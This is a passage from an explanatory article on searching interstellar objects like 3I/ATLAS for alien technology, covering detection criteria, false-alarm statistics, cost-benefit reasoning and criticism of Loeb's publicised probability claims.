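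- **Transmissions**, by radio or laser. A one-watt laser aimed at Earth would be easy to detect from four times the Sun's distance.

Some researchers advise observing each object throughout its passage, because a probe might transmit only once. The search should continue even if the object looks like a normal comet, since a device could be on or inside a natural body.

Colour alone is weak evidence that an object is artificial, because some asteroids have colours like those of the Tesla car that SpaceX launched in 2018. Even good criteria need strict thresholds when many objects are tested. Davenport and colleagues list nine kinds of observation and cite a forecast that the new Rubin Observatory in Chile will find between 6 and 51 interstellar objects in ten years. One test of each kind on 51 objects would make 459 tests. If each test had a 1% chance of a false alarm, there would be four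 or five false alarms on average. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 1%, each test's chance of a false alarm would have to be about 1 in 46,000.

Nobody can yet set reliable thresholds for judging whether an interstellar object is alien technology. Davenport and colleagues think a scale for scoring these objects, like Loeb's, is premature because astronomers know of only three and don't know what is normal. As the sample grows, Davenport and colleagues would compare each new object with other interstellar objects as well as comets from our own system. Astronomers need to know less about what is normal for interstellar objects to judge a sign that nature is not known to produce, such as a narrow-band transmission from the object's position. They still have to check the raw data and, if possible, confirm the sign with an independent observation.

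A search can be worthwhile even when success is very unlikely. A $10,000 search with a one in ten million chance of detecting a transmitter would break even if a detection were worth $100 billion, and a confirmed alien probe might well be worth more. Most of the observations are also useful to comet researchers, who would pay for part of them anyway. Each silent object also lowers the upper limit on the fraction of such objects that transmit. At 95% confidence, that limit is about 63% after three silent objects and about 6% after 51.

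Loeb made a related argument in an interview quoted by WHQR (2025), saying that intelligence agencies take very improbable events seriously when the implications are large. That is a good reason to look, but it doesn't make the event more probable. Telling the public that the chance is 30 to 40% can do harm that a quiet search doesn't. Felton quotes a person on Reddit who feared that news about 3I/ATLAS would make society collapse, and the astronomer Bryan Gaensler, who worries that repeated false alarms will make people ignore a real discovery.

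Some claims also take more time to check than others. The radio search of 3I/ATLAS at Green Bank took five hours of one night. In early 2026 Loeb suggested that NASA send a Mars rover back several days' drive to examine a cylindrical object that he admitted was probably debris from the mission. The detour would have kept the only rover in the area from other work.
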